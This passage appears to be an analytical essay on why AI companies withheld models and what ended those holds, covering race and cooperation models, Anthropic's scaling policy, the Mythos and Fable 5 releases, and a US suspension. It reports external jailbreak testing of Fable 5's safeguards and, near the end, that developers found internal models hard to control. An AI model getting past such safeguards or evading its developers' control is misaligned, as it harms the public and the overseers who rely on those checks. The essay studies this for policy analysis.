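Claude may well have improved during the delay. Anthropic had kept it for safety research, and in its March statement the company mentioned Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles and reduces the need for human ratings. But Anthropic gave no safety scores in the statement and did not cite better behaviour as the reason it had begun deploying Claude.

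In the same statement, Anthropic also wrote that too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers working only on systems far behind the best ones, and that it needed experience of putting safety research into real products. Both would have been reasons to release Claude even if the gap had not narrowed. Anthropic also planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its models' abilities and safety directly, rather than by comparison with what rivals had released.

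## How long voluntary caution lasted under competition

Google kept its chatbot from the public for more than three years, then released it 111 days after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that competition ended its caution. But OpenAI released the full GPT-2 with no rival product on the market, and Microsoft never brought Tay back.

### Nine holds and what ended them

The table shows how long each company withheld a model, or open access to it, from the public. The count starts when the company announced or withdrew the model, except for Claude and GPT-4, where it starts at the end of training. The table leaves out partial cases such as DialoGPT, which was released without a decoder.

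| Model | Held back | Length | What ended the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | From 24 March 2016 | Never ended | Nothing |
| GPT-2, full size | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Mainly replication by others |
| Meena, later LaMDA | 28 January 2020 to 21 March 2023 | 1,148 days | A rival's release |
| GPT-3, open access | June 2020 to 18 November 2021 | About 17 months | OpenAI's view that its safeguards had improved |
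| Lee Luda | January 2021 to 2022 | At least a year | A rebuilt version |
| Claude | Summer 2022 to 14 March 2023 | About 7 to 9 months | Rivals' releases |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 to 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | A planned launch after safety work |
| Sparrow | From September 2022 | Never ended | Nothing; Google launched Bard instead |
| Galactica's demo | From 17 November 2022 | Never ended | Nothing |

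Six of the nine holds ended, and a rival's release was the main cause for only two of them, Google's and Anthropic's. No company released a model because the model had reached a safety score published in advance. No court or regulator ordered any of these holds, although Korean authorities investigated Lee Luda after Scatter Lab suspended it.

The permanent holds are weaker evidence of lasting caution than they seem, because a company can abandon one product for good and still launch the next one quickly. Microsoft introduced Zo nine months after withdrawing Tay, and Meta released Llama to researchers three months after closing Galactica's demo.

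Nine cases can show how competition ended a particular hold, but they are too few to give a typical length or a reliable rate. Six of the holds ended, none of them with a model passing a published safety test. If those six were a random sample of all such holds, there would be a 5% chance of finding none even if 39% of all holds ended that way (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The six cases aren't independent either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released their models within seven days in March 2023, when the whole industry was reacting to ChatGPT. Counting those three as one case raises the 39% to 53%.

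### The race model

Nine years before ChatGPT, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition might erode caution. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, describes a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, but they wrote that the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

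A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8 and lab B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A takes every precaution, its safety level is 1 and its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that score by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. B does so because winning this way is worth almost 0.7 to it, while letting A win safely is worth only 0.5.

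A therefore has to cut its safety too, to 0.6, where B no longer gains by undercutting it. A's score is then 0.2, and B would have to reduce its safety to 0.3 to match it. Winning would then be worth 0.3 to B, the same as letting A win (0.6 × 0.5). So A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, A's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, A could be completely safe. Both labs do worse by racing than if they had agreed on full safety, which would have been worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, rather than 0.6 and 0.3.

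Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from their formulas with µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each lab knows | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

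A lab has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

### When companies can hold back together

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that the teams could reduce the danger by building trust and agreeing not to race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield examined when companies would keep such an agreement. All three worked at OpenAI, which was then releasing GPT-2 in stages. They defined cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of safety work and expecting the others to do the same, while remaining free to compete on everything else.

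Take two labs that can each wait until a model is safe enough or rush it out. Suppose that each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both rush. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A lab that thinks its rival will wait with probability p should wait if

6p + 0(1 − p) > 5p + 3(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 75%. If waiting alone were less costly, and paid 2 instead of 0, the lab would need only 50% confidence in its rival. But if rushing alone paid 7 instead of 5, no amount of trust would make waiting worthwhile.

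Askell and colleagues identify five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a large benefit when everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that exploits others' care, and a large loss when nobody is careful. Cooperation is harder between close competitors because each can gain more by abandoning it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which fear of coming second makes competitors race, however large the shared catastrophe might be. This is plausible if a rival's disaster would hurt a company as much as its own, because staying out of the race would not protect it.

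Askell and colleagues also warn that the first company to move may not gain the advantage their analysis assumes, which is at least a moderate one. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Google had largely caught up by the end of 2025, so coming second with a chatbot hurt it less than its executives feared in December 2022.

### What fits the record and what doesn't

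Google's behaviour partly fits the race model. For 1,037 days after it announced Meena, it faced no comparable public chatbot and could wait. It relaxed its standards within weeks of facing a serious rival.

But in the race model, a lab with a comfortable lead still finishes first, only more safely. Google stopped before the finish and refused even a small research release. One likely reason is that a rude or dishonest chatbot mainly hurts the company that made it, whereas a disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone. Google therefore had a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

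The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. Google relaxed its standards after OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT, which would make no sense if the launch had ended the race. A better fit is the perpetual race described by Askell and colleagues, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead.

GPT-2 fits neither theory well. OpenAI released the full model because others had replicated it and withholding it no longer worked, not to beat a competitor's product.

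RLHF came into use at about the same time as the competition, which makes it harder to tell whether better training or competition led to the 2023 releases. Anthropic was already training an assistant with RLHF by April 2022 and still withheld Claude, so better training was not enough to end that hold. The role of better training is less clear at Google, though the company deliberately lowered some of its standards.

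OpenAI's hurry in November 2022 fits the race model's account of how knowledge of rivals affects risk. Some executives reportedly feared being beaten to a launch, though no rival is known to have been close to one. OpenAI might have tested for longer if it had known its competitors' plans. In the model's two-lab example, labs that know only their own capabilities run a greater risk of disaster than labs that also know each other's. The difference depends on the level of enmity between the labs, e, and disappears when e is 1, where the chance of disaster is 67% in both cases.

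There is little sign that the labs cooperated before ChatGPT. Several withheld chatbots at the same time, but each had its own reasons. Anthropic came closest to cooperating, with a policy of letting others release first, but it kept that policy private, so no rival could promise to do the same.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a kind of commitment labs had lacked in 2022. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

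On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, 29 months after making it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

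Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests often didn't show whether a model had reached one of the levels. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Passing them didn't prove the risk was high, however, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

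Anthropic ended this promise because of competition, before the promise had been tested. It wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not. The promise also always had exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protection.

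The pledge had some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 and kept in the new version. But Williams and Freund write that the policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a level that could trigger a costly pause.

The February version still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the rule in the race model, where a lab can be as cautious as its lead allows, and it resembles Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude in 2022. But a model counts as highly capable only if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large,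 top research teams in certain sensitive fields.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the world had lost a useful warning, since a pause would have shown that Anthropic took a danger seriously. Anthropic kept revising the policy and had listed three more versions by 26 May 2026.

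### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it, even though the company had dropped its pledge six weeks earlier. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would give the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

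Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. It said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of that class before offering them to everyone. Its policy on pausing does not seem to have been the reason for the hold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, and its April announcement based the decision directly on the model's hacking ability. The hold was discretionary, like those before 2023, but Anthropic explained it more clearly.

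On 9 June, 63 days later, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

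Anthropic published some evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. Another tester made harmful hacking requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial, and Anthropic disclosed this and released the model.

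Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version. Anthropic said it had met the condition it set in April. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reported that Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. The timing makes investors' expectations a possible motive, but it doesn't show that they affected the decision.

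Anthropic's case is stronger than Google's was for Bard. Anthropic named the danger and set a condition for release in advance, then published test results that addressed it. It also kept restricting the version without the hacking safeguards. On 1 September the updated Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals. If the danger was the model's usefulness to attackers, Anthropic had not simply given up its caution when it released Fable 5.

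The objection is that Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only the safeguards keep them from the public. If a company withholds a model, the public can't jailbreak it. Anthropic wrote that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them. It never said how many hours of failed attacks would be enough, so the condition it set in April depended on its own judgement. Three days after the release, the US government decided that the safeguards might not be good enough.

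### The government's order

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company called this a narrow potential jailbreak and argued that it posed no greater risk than models already on the market. Yann LeCun, who had defended Galactica when he was at Meta, blamed the order on "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario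 Amodei.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

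Bove, citing Politico, wrote that Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But when the government used its legal powers to issue an order, Anthropic took the model offline and could not restore it for everyone until the government agreed.

But the suspension lasted only 19 days, less than a third as long as Anthropic's own hold on models of this class. The government had published no test that Fable 5 had to pass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, which is no more precise than Microsoft's condition for bringing back Tay. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the policy as volatile and noted that it had also cut off allies using the models for defence.

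### Did rules and outsiders make holds last longer?

| Restriction | Length | Who could end it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 29 months; no pause on record | Anthropic | Expected competition |
| No general release of a Mythos-class model | 63 days | Anthropic | New safeguards, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | The US government | Talks with Anthropic |
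| Mythos models without the hacking safeguards | Since April 2026, with access widening | Anthropic, in consultation with the government | Still in force in October 2026 |

Google's hold on LaMDA, which depended entirely on executives' discretion, lasted longer than any later hold that ended. This doesn't prove that rules were useless, because companies were developing models much faster in 2026, and a two-month delay put a lab further behind its competitors than it would have in 2020. Labs also had far more customers and income at stake.

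The written framework seems to have done more to improve Anthropic's safeguards than to delay releases. It also made the company's retreat visible, because Anthropic published the old and new versions of its policy and critics could compare them line by line. Google, by contrast, lowered its standards for chatbots in internal meetings, and the public learned about it from leaks. But Anthropic had written its own rules and could change them, and it did so when it thought they might become burdensome.

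Outside evaluators could find problems but not stop a release. The UK institute's progress towards a jailbreak did not delay Fable 5. Under Anthropic's February policy, outside experts review some of its risk reports and publish their disagreements, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

One brief order is weak evidence about law in general. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation and liability make failures expensive for all of them. They also note that the American nuclear industry's voluntary inspection scheme is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary scheme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. A lasting rule of this kind would also put a careful company at less of a disadvantage,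 because its competitors would have to be careful too.

The United States had nothing like that in the summer of 2026. An executive order on 2 June asked companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, but did not require it. The period was reportedly 90 days before lobbying (Chatham House). Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied without a public order, so a request can sometimes work, although a company may be more willing to agree just after the government has shut down a competitor's model.

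### Models kept for internal use

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

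Two close competitors can consider restraint without contradicting the race model, because a company loses less by keeping a model in-house if its own staff can use it to build the next one. A lab that withholds a model in 2026 gives up sales, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, but the model can still help it get ahead in research.

A model can also be dangerous without being released. Anthropic made this point in its response to Axios, and its February policy requires risk reports to cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Keeping a chatbot like Tay from the public removed most of the danger, but if a model's own developers struggle to control it, withholding it removes only the danger that comes from outside users.
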